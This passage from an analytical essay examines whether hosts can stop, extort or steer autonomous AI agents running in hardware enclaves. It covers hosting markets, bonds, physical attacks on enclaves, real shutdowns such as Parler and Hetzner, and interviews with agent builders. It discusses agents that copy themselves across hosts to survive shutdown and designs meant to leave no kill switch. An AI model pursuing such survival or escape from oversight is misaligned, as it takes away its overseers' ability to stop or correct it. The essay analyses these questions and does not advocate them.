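4. The key service records the internet address that the request came from. All later requests from this virtual machine must come from the same address.
5. The virtual machine joins a private network, and Targon assigns customers' programs to it.
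6. About every 72 minutes, an outside checker called a validator sends the machine a random number. The machine returns a fresh attestation containing that number and a report from its graphics processors (GPUs), and the validator forwards it to the key service. If anything is wrong, Targon marks the machine offline.
7. The validators calculate how much each owner contributed and record the results on a blockchain, which averages them and pays the owners.

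This adds up to 20 checks a day. Between checks, Targon's scheduling software, Kubernetes, drops any machine it can't reach and restarts the affected programs on others. This works when a host cuts the power or freezes the virtual machine. But a host that blocks only the agent's payments still gets paid, because its machine stays reachable and its attestation stays valid.

The restarted program may also lack data it needs. Patidar and colleagues made the encrypted disks unusable on any other machine so that an owner can't copy a disk and run it elsewhere. If the payment agent kept its wallet key only on the old disk, the new copy starts without the key and would need one of the backups described in the previous section.

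The fixed internet address serves the same purpose but has a harsher side effect. If the owner's address changes for any reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the owner has to request a new machine. An internet provider could accidentally lock the agent's disk for good by giving the owner a new address, and a hostile owner could change the address deliberately to do the same without touching the enclave.

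Patidar and colleagues' threat model excludes an owner who powers off the hardware, as do AMD's and Intel's. Targon tries to make any one host's refusal to run a program unimportant, without trying to prevent that host from stopping it.

### The parts of Targon that remain central

Most of the machinery that makes the owners replaceable belongs to Manifold Labs.

| Part | Who runs it | What a refusal or failure does to a program |
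|---|---|---|
| Image Gateway | Manifold Labs | Existing machines keep running, but owners can't get new or replacement ones |
| Key service | Manifold Labs | A machine that restarts can't unlock its disk, and running machines fail their next check |
| Kubernetes control plane | Manifold Labs | Can remove the program from every machine, or never assign it to one |
| Tower, which sets the owners' pay | Manifold Labs | Can cut the pay for one type of machine until its owners leave |
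| Trust Authority | Intel | No machine can prove that it is genuine, so disks stay locked at start-up and checks fail |
| Validators | Many separate parties | One that refuses to forward a check can be outvoted by the others |

Only the last row has real redundancy. Even there, the validators all forward their results to one key service and have no access of their own to Intel's verification.

An owner can stop only the programs on its own machines, but Manifold Labs can stop a program on any owner's machines without breaking into an enclave. Somebody who wanted to shut down an agent on Targon could take a request or court order to Manifold Labs instead of tracking down the agent's anonymous host.

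Intel's position is different because its Trust Authority service checks machines and doesn't choose which programs run on them, so Intel couldn't easily use it to stop one agent without affecting other programs. But if the service went down for longer than 72 minutes, no machine on the network would pass its next check, and Kubernetes would have no machine to move programs to.

### Phala and Akash

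Phala, whose key service appeared in the previous section, also sells confidential virtual machines. By its own count, it ended 2025 with 813 of them running and 398 paying customers. In November 2025 it began closing an older network of about 29,000 SGX machines because Intel had shifted its plans from SGX to TDX.

Phala's new service instead runs on machines at hosting companies of the same kind as OVH and OpenMetal, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves. Phala's figures count virtual machines and customers but not hosting companies, so they don't show how many hosts would have to refuse an agent before it had nowhere to run.

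The customer, in any case, deals with Phala. On its product page, *Trusted AI*, as of November 2026, Phala promises 99.9% uptime, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year. That promise is useful, but it comes from a single company that can withdraw it. A fault in the shared software can also affect customers on every host. In June 2026 Phala published a notice about a vulnerability in the interface that customers use to manage their machines.

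Akash has no equivalent of Targon's control plane. Customers can lease directly from several owners and run a copy of their program with each. But the market is small. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari, gives an average of 58 active owners in the first quarter of 2026, down from 63 the quarter before. The number of GPUs on offer fell by more than half, to 334. AMBCrypto later counted 61 owners and 217 available GPUs.

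Most of Akash's customers don't stay long. They signed 43,540 new leases in the quarter, or about 484 a day, and an average of 583 leases were active at any time. Dividing the number of active leases by the number signed per day gives an average lease of about 1.2 days, or 29 hours. Some customers surely stay for months, but Akash's providers have much more experience with short jobs than with keeping one program running for years.

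Only some of the 58 owners could host an agent in an enclave. Akash introduced enclaves in 2026, and customers can request one by adding a single line to their order. Osuri warns in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that these customers may get no bids because few owners offer the service yet, and that Akash is still building the tools for attestation. Without attestation, customers have no proof that they got the enclave they requested.

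Until June 2026, an Akash owner could close a lease without warning. A customer can now require a notice period of between an hour and 30 days, during which the blockchain rejects the owner's attempt to close the lease and the customer keeps paying. But Akash Network's *Reclamation* states that owners don't offer this by default. The rule also doesn't prevent an owner that is willing to lose the rent from turning off the machine.

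When an owner closes a lease on Akash, the customer has to reopen the bidding to find another owner. An agent that is its own customer can't do this once it has stopped running, so it needs a second copy running elsewhere or a person who will do it.

Other owners may also refuse to host the agent. Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* proposes a dashboard that would let owners close leases and refuse customers who pay from particular wallets. If owners shared a list of unwanted wallets, they could shut an agent out of much of a market with 58 owners. The agent could pay from a new wallet if somebody were willing to fund it.

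### What several hosts have in common

Suppose the payment agent has copies on three hosts, each of which is down 2% of the time. If their outages are independent, the share of the time when all three are down is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or 0.0008%. That is about four minutes a year, compared with more than a week for one host.

Now suppose there is also something that takes down all three hosts together, and that it happens 0.5% of the time. The result becomes

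0.005 + (0.995 × 0.000008) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%, which is 44 hours a year. Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause. A fourth host would save the agent about four minutes a year, and a fortieth would save it nothing noticeable.

On Targon, an outage of the key service or of Intel Trust Authority could make copies fail together. Copies on Akash don't depend on either service, but they could still fail together because of a shared data centre, a faulty software update or a flaw in one manufacturer's chips. Akash accepts both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, so a customer could split the copies between them. But the order doesn't specify the type of enclave, which depends on the owner's hardware, so the customer would have to choose owners by the hardware they use.

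A court order can make hosts in one country fail together, just as it can with the holders of a split key. For an agent that somebody wants to stop, this is probably a bigger risk than faulty hardware, and there is no good way to estimate its probability.

### What a bond has to cover

Spare hosts protect an agent against one owner's refusal. A bond is meant to make refusing unprofitable in the first place. Let B be the money a host would forfeit by stopping the agent, F the fees it would miss and G what it would gain. The bond deters a host that cares only about money if

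B + F > G

Akash Network has proposed bonds that depend on the size of the owner's equipment. For the highest of its trust ratings, an owner would deposit 200 AKT (Akash's own currency) for each GPU, 2 for each virtual processor, 1 for each gigabyte of memory and 8 for each terabyte of storage. An owner with 8 GPUs, 64 virtual processors, 512 gigabytes and 10 terabytes would deposit

1,600 + 128 + 512 + 80 = 2,320 AKT

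At the end of March 2026, when one AKT cost $0.50, this was worth $1,160. If the agent would have paid $5 a day for another 30 days, close to the average Akash lease that quarter, stopping the agent would also cost the host $150 in fees, for a total loss of $1,310.

Somebody who stood to make $2,000 from a missed payment could offer the host $1,500, and both would profit. If three separate owners each hosted a copy of the agent, that person would have to compensate all three, which would cost at least $3,930, more than the scheme would earn. Bonds and spare hosts therefore work better together than either does alone.

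The $1,310 figure is a generous estimate of how strongly the bond deters a host from stopping an agent. The host doesn't lose $150 if it can rent the machine to somebody else the next day. The bond's value also changes with the price of AKT. Between early February and late March 2026, 2,320 AKT ranged in value from about $650 to about $1,390. The owner also posts one bond for all its customers, so it could lose no more of the bond by stopping 50 agents at once than by stopping one.

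A host that stops an agent may not lose its bond. Akash's proposal lets the currency's holders vote to confiscate some or all of a host's bond, mainly when the host has lied about its equipment. Failing to provide the promised service is grounds for confiscation only for hosts with the top rating, who must publish a service commitment. For all other hosts, B is zero when they merely stop an agent.

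Even a top-rated owner might win the vote, since it can be hard to show whose fault a stoppage was. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) reports that customers usually blamed the owner when a lease closed, although the cause was sometimes an empty deposit or a fault in their own program. If voters would punish the host in only one case out of four, the expected cost of stopping the agent falls to

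0.25 × $1,160 + $150 = $440

The proposal also appears to let an owner avoid the penalty for stopping an agent. The penalty takes a share of the money still on deposit, and requesting a withdrawal reduces that amount immediately, although the owner waits 21 days to receive the money. An owner could ask for its bond back and stop the agent the same day. Anyone watching the blockchain would see the owner lose its rating, but perhaps too late to move the agent.

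Akash would add a penalty to the owner's reputation. To get one of the two highest ratings, an owner must have ended no more than 2% of its recent leases early. An owner with 750 leases, the Akash average for a quarter, could end 15 early and keep its rating, which is enough for a host that wants to cut off one particular customer.

Akash's plan introduces the new ratings with enforcement switched off, so none of this applies at first. The amounts could also be much higher. A bond of $100,000 would deter most people who wanted to block a small payment, but it would also drive away owners of a single spare server, and the market needs them to have many hosts.

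### What unknown hosts can do with physical access

A large cloud company uses guards, cameras and identity checks to control who gets near its servers, but a stranger who rents out a machine at home can open it whenever they like. In the autumn of 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that let someone with this kind of physical access defeat an enclave cheaply.

The Ritual essay gives the costs of two of the three attacks. WireTap needed less than $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes to extract the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. The researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, and received a secret that the network is meant to give only to genuine enclaves. TEE.fail cost about the same, took about 15 minutes and worked on TDX and on newer memory. Intel's standard checks gave its forged attestation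 their highest rating even though the measurements in it were nonsensical. A group including researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the third attack, Battering RAM, which used a device costing about $50 against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with older memory.

Intel and AMD exclude this kind of physical attack from their threat models. A software update can't fix the weakness, so the affected servers will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

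For a payment agent, this means a host that could only stop it may now also be able to steal its money. Adding hosts makes the agent harder to stop, but easier to steal from if each host has a full copy of the wallet key. The essay describes the same conflict for data in general, since having more operators makes it easier to catch a wrong result but harder to keep a secret.

The WireTap paper recommended that networks restrict who can join as a trusted machine. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such restrictions or added them.

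In their paper on Targon, Patidar and colleagues assume that a hostile owner has full physical control of the machine but that nobody can forge an attestation signature. Nine months before that paper came out, TEE.fail had shown that an attacker with physical access could forge one. It is unclear whether such a forgery would get past Intel Trust Authority. If it did, an owner could obtain the disk key and read whatever the disk held. That risk makes Targon hard to recommend for an agent with a valuable wallet, however well it copes with a host that leaves.

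### Finding out who owns the server

An agent with copies on three anonymous hosts may have one host with three accounts. Attestation can't show whether the hosts have different owners. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) explains that an Intel attestation contains codes that identify the machine but not its owner. The chip's manufacturer, which signs the attestation, doesn't know who bought the server. Even Google's cloud has this gap. The Ritual essay points out that anyone could run the start-up firmware that Google publishes and produce an attestation that looks like one from Google.

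Intel has proposed to fill the gap with a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. Flashbots describes how it would work. Each processor has a permanent number, and each server generates its own identity when it first starts. A cloud company keeps an inventory of its processors and signs an endorsement for each server's identity. A document from Intel links that identity to the processors inside the server. The identity also appears in the server's attestations, so a customer who trusts the signer can match it to the endorsement and learn who owns the server.

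This would give a customer someone to sue and let them check that three copies of an agent run on servers with three different owners. The calculations for both outages and bonds depend on the owners being different.

If thieves take a server and nobody resets it, it keeps its identity and can still pass as one of the cloud company's servers until its endorsement expires or somebody revokes it. Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise owners to choose a shorter period.

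A POE also doesn't show what software the owner runs outside the enclave. Flashbots has a design for that, called Data Center Execution Assurance. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) describes how it ties the attestation to evidence from a TPM, a security component that records what a server loaded as it started. The cloud company vouches for the TPM, so the combined evidence can show where the program is running and, if the customer rents the whole server, which hypervisor started there. Rezabek tested the design on TDX servers in Google's cloud. It works only where the cloud company gives customers access to the TPM, and not all do. The extra evidence is of limited use against the risk of an agent being stopped, because an approved hypervisor can pause a guest as easily as an unapproved one.

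Neither system is ready for a customer choosing a host today. Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for making POEs in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, but so far the tool only reads out the identities that an owner would need to sign. Phala and several other projects have turned to human witnesses, who confirm that a given company controls a given machine. This works without the manufacturer's help, but somebody has to check every processor.

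Proof of ownership does not change the owner's power over the server, but it may make that power easier for others to use. Customers can look up the host's name and hold it to its promises, but a government or an angry creditor can also use the name to find the host and ask it to switch the agent off.

For now, the big clouds have an advantage because some of them already sign statements about their own machines. Secret Network lets servers on Microsoft's Azure join without individual approval, while other servers must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. If most members joined through Azure, the network would be well protected from strangers with $1,000 of equipment, but Microsoft could switch most of it off.

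## Recorded shutdowns and what builders of such agents say

There appears to be no public record of a host deliberately stopping an AI agent that ran in an enclave. But hosts have cut off many other customers, both on purpose and by accident. None of the best-known cases depended on whether the host could read the customer's memory, so an enclave would not have kept those customers online.

### Amazon and Parler

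Parler was a social network that did little moderation and attracted many American conservatives. It had rented servers from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), since 2018, and by January 2021 was paying more than $300,000 a month, according to BuzzFeed News. On 9 January, three days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight the next day. AWS wrote that it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, that Parler had still not taken down much of what AWS reported, and that Parler's plan to use volunteer moderators would not work.

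Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, went offline overnight and sued in the morning, asking a judge to order AWS to restore the service. The contract gave a customer 30 days to fix a breach, and Parler had had about a day. But the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains that the next clause let AWS end the contract "immediately upon notice" whenever it had grounds to suspend the customer, and any breach was grounds. Parler had not denied that it was in breach. The judge refused the request on 21 January. Because this was an emergency ruling, made before either side had gathered evidence from the other, it doesn't settle who would have won at trial.

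The fees didn't deter AWS. Its employees had publicly called for a ban, and thousands of people had signed a petition. A bond would have to be far larger than the roughly $1,160 that Akash's proposal would take from an owner with eight GPUs to outweigh such pressure.

Encryption wouldn't have helped Parler either. TechCentral reports that when Amazon suspends a customer, it relies on public evidence, such as screenshots, rather than data stored on its servers. An agent that posts on X or pays through a public ledger also leaves public evidence, however well the enclave hides its memory.

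AWS promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move it elsewhere, and Parler's chief executive expected the site to be offline for up to a week. About a week later, only a page with a statement from him had returned. Lanxon and Thomson (2021), in *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time*, traced the page to a new host, DDoS-Guard. The network itself returned on 15 February, five weeks after the shutdown, and SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) notes that its older posts were gone. The network's new host was SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles, whose chief executive said the company did not condone hate but supported "the right to private judgment", according to Turton (2021), in *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*.

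Parler had money, staff, lawyers and a promise that its data was safe, but it still needed five weeks to get back online. It also revised its community guidelines and promised to remove posts that incite violence, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. An agent in an enclave would find it harder to change its behaviour, because whoever governs its keys would have to approve the changed program.

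### Hetzner and Solana

Hetzner, a German hosting company, objected to a whole type of software, whereas Amazon had objected to what one customer allowed on its site. In August 2022 Hetzner said that running blockchain nodes on its servers broke its terms of service, and The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences* (2022) reported that the company was still deciding what to do about customers who ran them. In early November it blocked Solana, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum.

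Solana depends on validators, computers that check transactions and vote on new blocks. Each vote counts in proportion to the validator's stake, the money that people have committed to it. When Hetzner blocked access to its servers, more than 1,000 validators with 22% of all the stake went offline, according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*. The network kept running because Solana needs validators with two thirds of the stake to agree, so it stalls only if more than a third of the stake drops out.

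CryptoPotato reported that many of the validators were running again at rival companies by the next day. Their owners had lost little more than some rewards. The validators recovered much faster than Parler, partly because a validator can fetch the shared ledger from its peers, while nobody else had a working copy of Parler. Moving was also easier because other hosts were happy to take the business.

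After the August statement, owners had more than two months to leave, and many stayed. CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* describes a notice from Hetzner asking one validator to remove its Solana software. A rule like Hetzner's might also apply to an agent that only signs blockchain payments and never runs a node. Anyone choosing a host for such an agent should read the terms first, which would have saved a thousand validators from being blocked.

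Although Solana had looked well spread out, a single decision by the hosting company Hetzner took it about two thirds of the way to a stoppage in 2022. Helius' later *Measuring Solana's Decentralization* counts 1,414 validators, none with more than 3.2% of the stake, and cites the usual estimate that at least 19 independent parties would have to conspire to stop new blocks. Helius thinks the true number is lower because one owner can run several validators anonymously. The estimate also leaves out the companies that rent servers to the validators, so it doesn't measure how much of the network one of them could take offline.

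### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Accidents have stopped far more software than either of these bans. Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on, became unreachable in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address. Three copies of one program apply updates to those entries. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old set of addresses over a new one. Another copy, which was clearing out old data, then deleted the old set, leaving no addresses, and the software couldn't repair the damage by itself.

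Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, the system that launches new servers had a backlog too large to work through, and the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours in total.

An Amazon outage disrupted Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, and the broker Robinhood. Weiss (2025), in *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet*, recalls that an earlier Amazon fault in April had briefly hit two other exchanges, Binance and KuCoin. The Defiant reports in *AWS Outage Takes Down Coinbase* that Infura, a service many programs use to reach blockchains, had a widespread outage. Users reportedly couldn't move funds between Ethereum and Base, Coinbase's own blockchain. No single company is meant to control the assets these services deal in, but people reach them through ordinary cloud servers.

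AWS says that existing servers stayed healthy throughout, so an agent already running in Virginia that night would have kept running. It might still have been unable to pay, if it reached its payment network through Infura. If it had crashed at three in the morning, its replacement would probably have had to wait until well into the day, because new servers either failed to launch or started without a working network connection. A spare copy that somebody has to launch after the failure is therefore much less useful than one that is already running.

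Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, but those copies fell behind the ones in Virginia. An agent that looked up its last payment in an outdated copy could have missed it and paid twice, the same mistake that a hostile host causes by restoring an old backup. For nearly three hours, customers also couldn't open support cases, because a faulty subsystem locked legitimate users out.

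### Google and Railway

Suspending a customer's account is normally a deliberate act, but in an instructive case from 2026 it happened by mistake. On 19 May, an automated process at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other people's software on its own machines and on servers rented from Amazon and Google. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) calls the suspension incorrect and says it also hit many other Google customers, with no individual warning beforehand.

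Railway's alarms went off at 22:10 UTC. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent request. But the virtual machines were still off, the disks were unreachable and the network was down, and each had to be recovered separately. The last disk came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30, and customers' programs were still returning after 04:00. Railway says the outage lasted about eight hours.

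Railway had spread its customers' programs over three sets of machines, and the two outside Google kept running. But the equipment that directs visitors to the right machine relied on routing information from a service hosted at Google, and it could use a saved copy for only a limited time. When that copy expired, every program on Railway became unreachable in every region, including the programs that were still running. This is a real case of the shared failure in the calculation for hosting markets.

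An agent that only sends payments might have survived this on a machine outside Google, because the programs there were running and the missing directions were for incoming traffic. An agent in an enclave on Google's side could have fared much worse than an ordinary program. If its wallet's key was held only in memory, the shutdown would have made its money permanently inaccessible, even though Google reversed its mistake within minutes.

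The agent's owner would also have had nobody at Google to complain to, since the contract with Google was Railway's. InfoQ (2026) quotes a customer who made an emergency move of a business application to Microsoft's Azure because of the outage. It also reports that Google had published no explanation for suspending the account. Railway has since said it will stop depending on any one provider for its core services.

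Two other events of 2026 show different ways a program can go offline without anyone targeting it. On 15 July, a cooling failure in one of Google's European data centres interrupted three of the company's services for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). A month earlier, the US government made the AI company Anthropic turn off new models after an export ban, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. An agent that used one of those models would have been unable to make decisions, even though its server still worked.

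### What the cases can't tell

These cases don't show how often hosts cut off their customers. They became public because the customers were large or the dispute was political. Railway says Google's mistaken suspension hit many accounts, and the one with a published timeline is Railway's. The reports also come mostly from interested parties. Amazon explained its own outage, and Railway explained one that it blames largely on Google.

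No recorded case involves an agent in an enclave, but this is weak evidence that hosts leave such agents alone, because there have been few of these agents and most have been small. If a host froze an obscure agent for a weekend, the agent's followers would see that its account had stopped posting, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was the host, a crash or an unpaid bill.

### What builders of these agents expect

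For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience of what they call decentralized AI agents, which run on blockchains or in enclaves and hold their own keys. The first eight were two developers at decentralized cloud providers, the founder of a network of crowd-sourced hardware, a developer who worked on blockchain risk, a game developer, a manager at a finance company, the creator of a blockchain social app and an academic researcher. The other five were added later.

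The original interviews were calls of 60 to 90 minutes about why people deploy these agents, what obstacles they face and what would happen if something went wrong. The researchers also transcribed talks from a 2025 Ethereum summit whose speakers included Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. One researcher sorted the material into themes and the others reviewed the result.

Several interviewees described the ideal agent as one that runs without human intervention after launch and that nobody can easily edit or manipulate. Hu and colleagues found that the main motive for deploying one was that people trusted the machine and its security technology more than they trusted human operators or centralized systems. One developer said people trust an agent with a token because the agent holds the keys and no human can suddenly sell everything. Another, whose agent ran entirely in an enclave, stressed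 that the agent's developer couldn't get into its email or Twitter account. Hu and colleagues also list resistance to censorship as a reason for building such agents, but these two examples are about keeping people from taking the agent over, which an enclave is good at.

Three of the interviewees said that you could deactivate an agent by taking away what it runs on. The game developer thought that an agent written entirely as blockchain contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that most of today's agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". (An API is a connection that lets one program use another, such as a language model.) The finance manager pointed out that the models aren't on a blockchain and that the agents mostly interact on centralized platforms. The Infura outage five weeks after the study's second version came out fits these comments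 fairly well.

The team behind SPORE.FUN, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and breed new agents, built in a shutdown rule. The server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. Nobody has to decide to stop the agent at the time, but its survival depends on traders. Someone with enough money could try to shut it down, without access to its server, by pushing the token's price down for two weeks.

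Hu and colleagues go further than their interviewees. They write that whoever deploys such an agent cannot shut it down afterwards, and they quote a developer who called it very difficult to have a kill switch inside an enclave. For an agent on a single rented server, this claim is wrong, or at least overlooks the host's ability to turn off the server from outside the enclave. The claim is more plausible for an agent that can pay many independent hosts and restart on any of them, though it still assumes that the agent's keys survive and that no shared service can cut it off.

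The same developer raised the better problem of how to prove that an agent has been shut down for good. Attestation can show that a program was running, but no signature can prove that every copy has stopped. If a key service will release the agent's key to any approved server, a host that has switched off its machine can confirm only that the agent isn't running there.

The other governance problems were about responsibility. It's unclear who answers for what an agent does, because it has no legal standing and, as the hardware founder put it, no body to punish. One developer's team had concluded that it was responsible for its own agent. Although somebody else had launched the coin connected with the agent, the developer said, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". The team based its responsibility on its power to keep the agent running, though it might have pointed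 to the code or the keys. This is one developer's reading of the law, and whether the law requires anyone to be able to stop an agent is a separate question.

Agents can also go wrong when nobody can correct them. People flooded the Twitter feed of one SPORE.FUN agent with posts about a token until the agent believed that it owned the token. A developer suggested human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. But as Hu and colleagues point out, a kill switch or any similar remedy restores the human control that the enclave was supposed to remove.

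The study has the usual weaknesses of early work on a small field. The researchers found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, so the group probably shares acquaintances and some opinions. Most were developers and industry pioneers, and at least three worked for, or had founded, businesses that supply the infrastructure. A developer who says that agents collapse without their data feeds may well be right, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this or any other belief.

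### What TEE_HEE's makers said about their server

TEE_HEE's makers were more careful in 2024 than Hu and colleagues were a year later. Nous Research acknowledged in its announcement that the agent was "not distributed or peer to peer" and that its makers could unplug the one machine it ran on. The announcement lists confidentiality, integrity and attestation as security guarantees, but not availability. For the makers, autonomy meant that the agent alone held its accounts, so that no person could secretly post in its name. By that definition TEE_HEE could be fully autonomous even though its makers could shut it down, which is probably less than most people imagine when they hear that an agent is "free".

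Besides the server, TEE_HEE depended on OpenRouter, which ran its language model, and on X, where it posted. Its makers write that they trusted OpenRouter to process its requests faithfully. OpenRouter could have silenced the agent by closing the account, and X could have silenced it by suspending its profile, without affecting its wallet. The game developer and the finance manager described these dependencies to Hu and colleagues.

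The makers did give up some control, though. The email account linked to TEE_HEE's X profile had no recovery option, and its password also existed only in the enclave. If the makers had shut the machine down on day three, the seven-day timer would never have gone off, and they too would have been locked out of the account unless the machine could recover the passwords from its disk after a restart.

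## Does the power to stop an agent amount to control of it?

TEE_HEE's makers called their agent autonomous even though they could unplug it. Whether that makes sense depends on what counts as control. A host may have up to three powers over an agent:

- **Stopping:** the host ends, freezes or disconnects the agent.
- **Threatening:** the host gets something it wants because the agent, or the people behind it, fear a shutdown.
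- **Directing:** the host chooses what the agent does, such as whom it pays.

Any host can stop an agent running in an enclave on its server. The host's power to threaten the agent depends on what the agent would lose by leaving. The enclave should prevent the host from directing the agent, but a host that can stop and restart an agent can sometimes direct it anyway.

### The case that stopping is not control

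The host of the agent that must pay once a day can block every payment, but it can't sign one, read the wallet's key or change the amount. Similarly, a bank's electricity supplier could close the bank for a day, but it doesn't run the bank.

In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for a system that acts on its own perception and experience, and blockchain developers use it for a program that resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. They point out that a wallet makes an agent autonomous in neither sense, since an administrator can still shut down the server. An enclave adds resistance to tampering but not to censorship or shutdown, so an agent inside one is only partly autonomous in the blockchain developers' sense.

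The host's veto also matters less if the agent can leave. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, sort agents into four levels of independence:

1. A human sponsor pays for everything the agent uses.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs but is tied to one host, which can disable it however much money it has.
3. The agent can also rent servers from other hosts and start copies of itself there.
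4. The agent can also change its own code and tactics when its surroundings change.

From level 3 onwards, no single host can easily get rid of the agent. Qu and colleagues say that survival becomes practical when

rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

This condition describes averages, so it doesn't guarantee survival. If each copy starts new ones at an average rate of three a month, and hosts shut each copy down at an average rate of two, the number of copies tends to grow. But the first copy might be shut down before it starts another. If all these events are independent, a standard birth-death model gives a (2/3)ⁿ chance that every copy eventually disappears, where n is the number of copies at the start. That is 67% for one copy, 13% for five and under 2% for ten. The risk is higher if the copies share a service that can fail.

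### What a host can demand

Take an agent that earns $100 a day and needs two days and $50 to move to another host. By leaving, it would lose at most

2 × $100 + $50 = $250

A host that threatens to stop the agent unless it pays can get no more than $250, because an agent programmed to keep as much money as possible would leave rather than pay $251. Economists call this kind of pressure hold-up. One side waits until leaving has become expensive for the other, then demands better terms.

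Paying doesn't remove the threat, because the host can make the same demand again next month. An agent that expects this should compare the cost of moving with everything it would pay by staying. If it plans to run for another 100 days, the host can raise the rent by up to $2.50 a day before moving becomes cheaper.

The $250 limit applies only if the agent can restart elsewhere with its key. If the wallet holds $10,000 and the only copy of the key is on the host's machine, the host can threaten to make all of it unrecoverable. The limit also rises when the agent has no time to move. At 11 p.m., the host could demand up to $5,250 from an agent that will forfeit $5,000 if it misses a midnight payment.

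A spare copy already running with another host would cut the loss from $250 to about $50, because the agent would keep earning while it found a replacement. At $5 a day, the spare pays for itself only if hosts make such demands more than once every 40 days. Backing up the key is probably a better use of the agent's money, since it protects the $10,000.

A host can't extort money from an agent that has no way to pay it. The payment agent's program sends one fixed sum to one recipient, and the host can confirm this from the published code and the attestation. An agent that reads its email and uses a language model to decide what to do is easier to threaten, because it might decide to pay. The simpler agent's host could still threaten the agent's makers or the recipient waiting for the money.

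### Power that the host never uses

Most hosts will never threaten anybody, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even when nobody threatens them. In his account, one person dominates another if they have an unchecked capacity to interfere in the other's choices, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can do as they please only while the master allows it, and has good reason to keep the master happy.

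By this standard, a host has power over the people who rely on an agent as soon as the agent starts running. That power may deter them from trying some things at all. A developer who knows that a host has banned blockchain software might leave out a useful feature to be safe. The host wouldn't have to threaten the developer or even know about the feature, and there would be no shutdown to record.

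Pettit's theory is about people, so it applies more naturally to an agent's makers and users than to the agent. It's debatable whether a program has choices of its own for a host to interfere with, and one that sends the same payment every day has hardly any. Pettit also counts power as domination only if it is unchecked. A lease with 30 days' notice, a court that will enforce it and a competitor with spare servers all limit what a host can do at will. But a court can award compensation only after the host has acted, and moving to a competitor is of little use to an agent whose only key has disappeared.

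I think Pettit is right that people may adapt to a host's power without any bargaining, a possibility the $250 calculation leaves out.

 

It doesn't show that the host can direct the agent, though.

### How stopping can become steering

Some agents leave more to chance. For example, an agent might use a language model to choose which of ten projects gets a grant each day. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the agent may choose differently if it is run again with the same information. In this example, the host wants project C to get the grant, and C has a 10% chance on each run.

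The host lets the agent decide and holds back the outgoing payment while it works out from the traffic which project the agent chose. If the choice wasn't C, the host discards the payment, shuts the machine down and restarts it from its last saved state. If every run uses fresh randomness, the chance that C comes up at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is its chance in a single run. With p = 0.1 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At three minutes a run, the host needs an hour at most. It never reads the agent's memory or changes its program, and the payment it finally lets through has a genuine signature.

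The host can only select from what the agent might do anyway. A project that the agent has a 1% chance of choosing in each run would appear within 20 runs only 18% of the time, and one it would never choose won't appear at all. With the payment agent, the host has nothing to select from, because every run produces the same payment.

Guessing the result from encrypted traffic is also unreliable. Suppose C has a fair chance of 0.1 of being paid, and the host recognises nine in ten payments to C but mistakes one in ten of the other payments for a payment to C. In any one run, the chance of a correct match is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the chance of a false one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So when the host lets a payment through, it goes to C only half the time, though that is still five times C's fair chance.

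The attack works only if the host can infer the result before it takes effect, return the agent to the same state, and get a different result from the next run. A designer can try to prevent each of these.

An agent can hide the result by padding its payments and sending them at a fixed time through one intermediary. The host can still block the day's payment, but it can't tell whether doing so would serve its interests. Pass and colleagues designed a coin toss that relies on the same idea.

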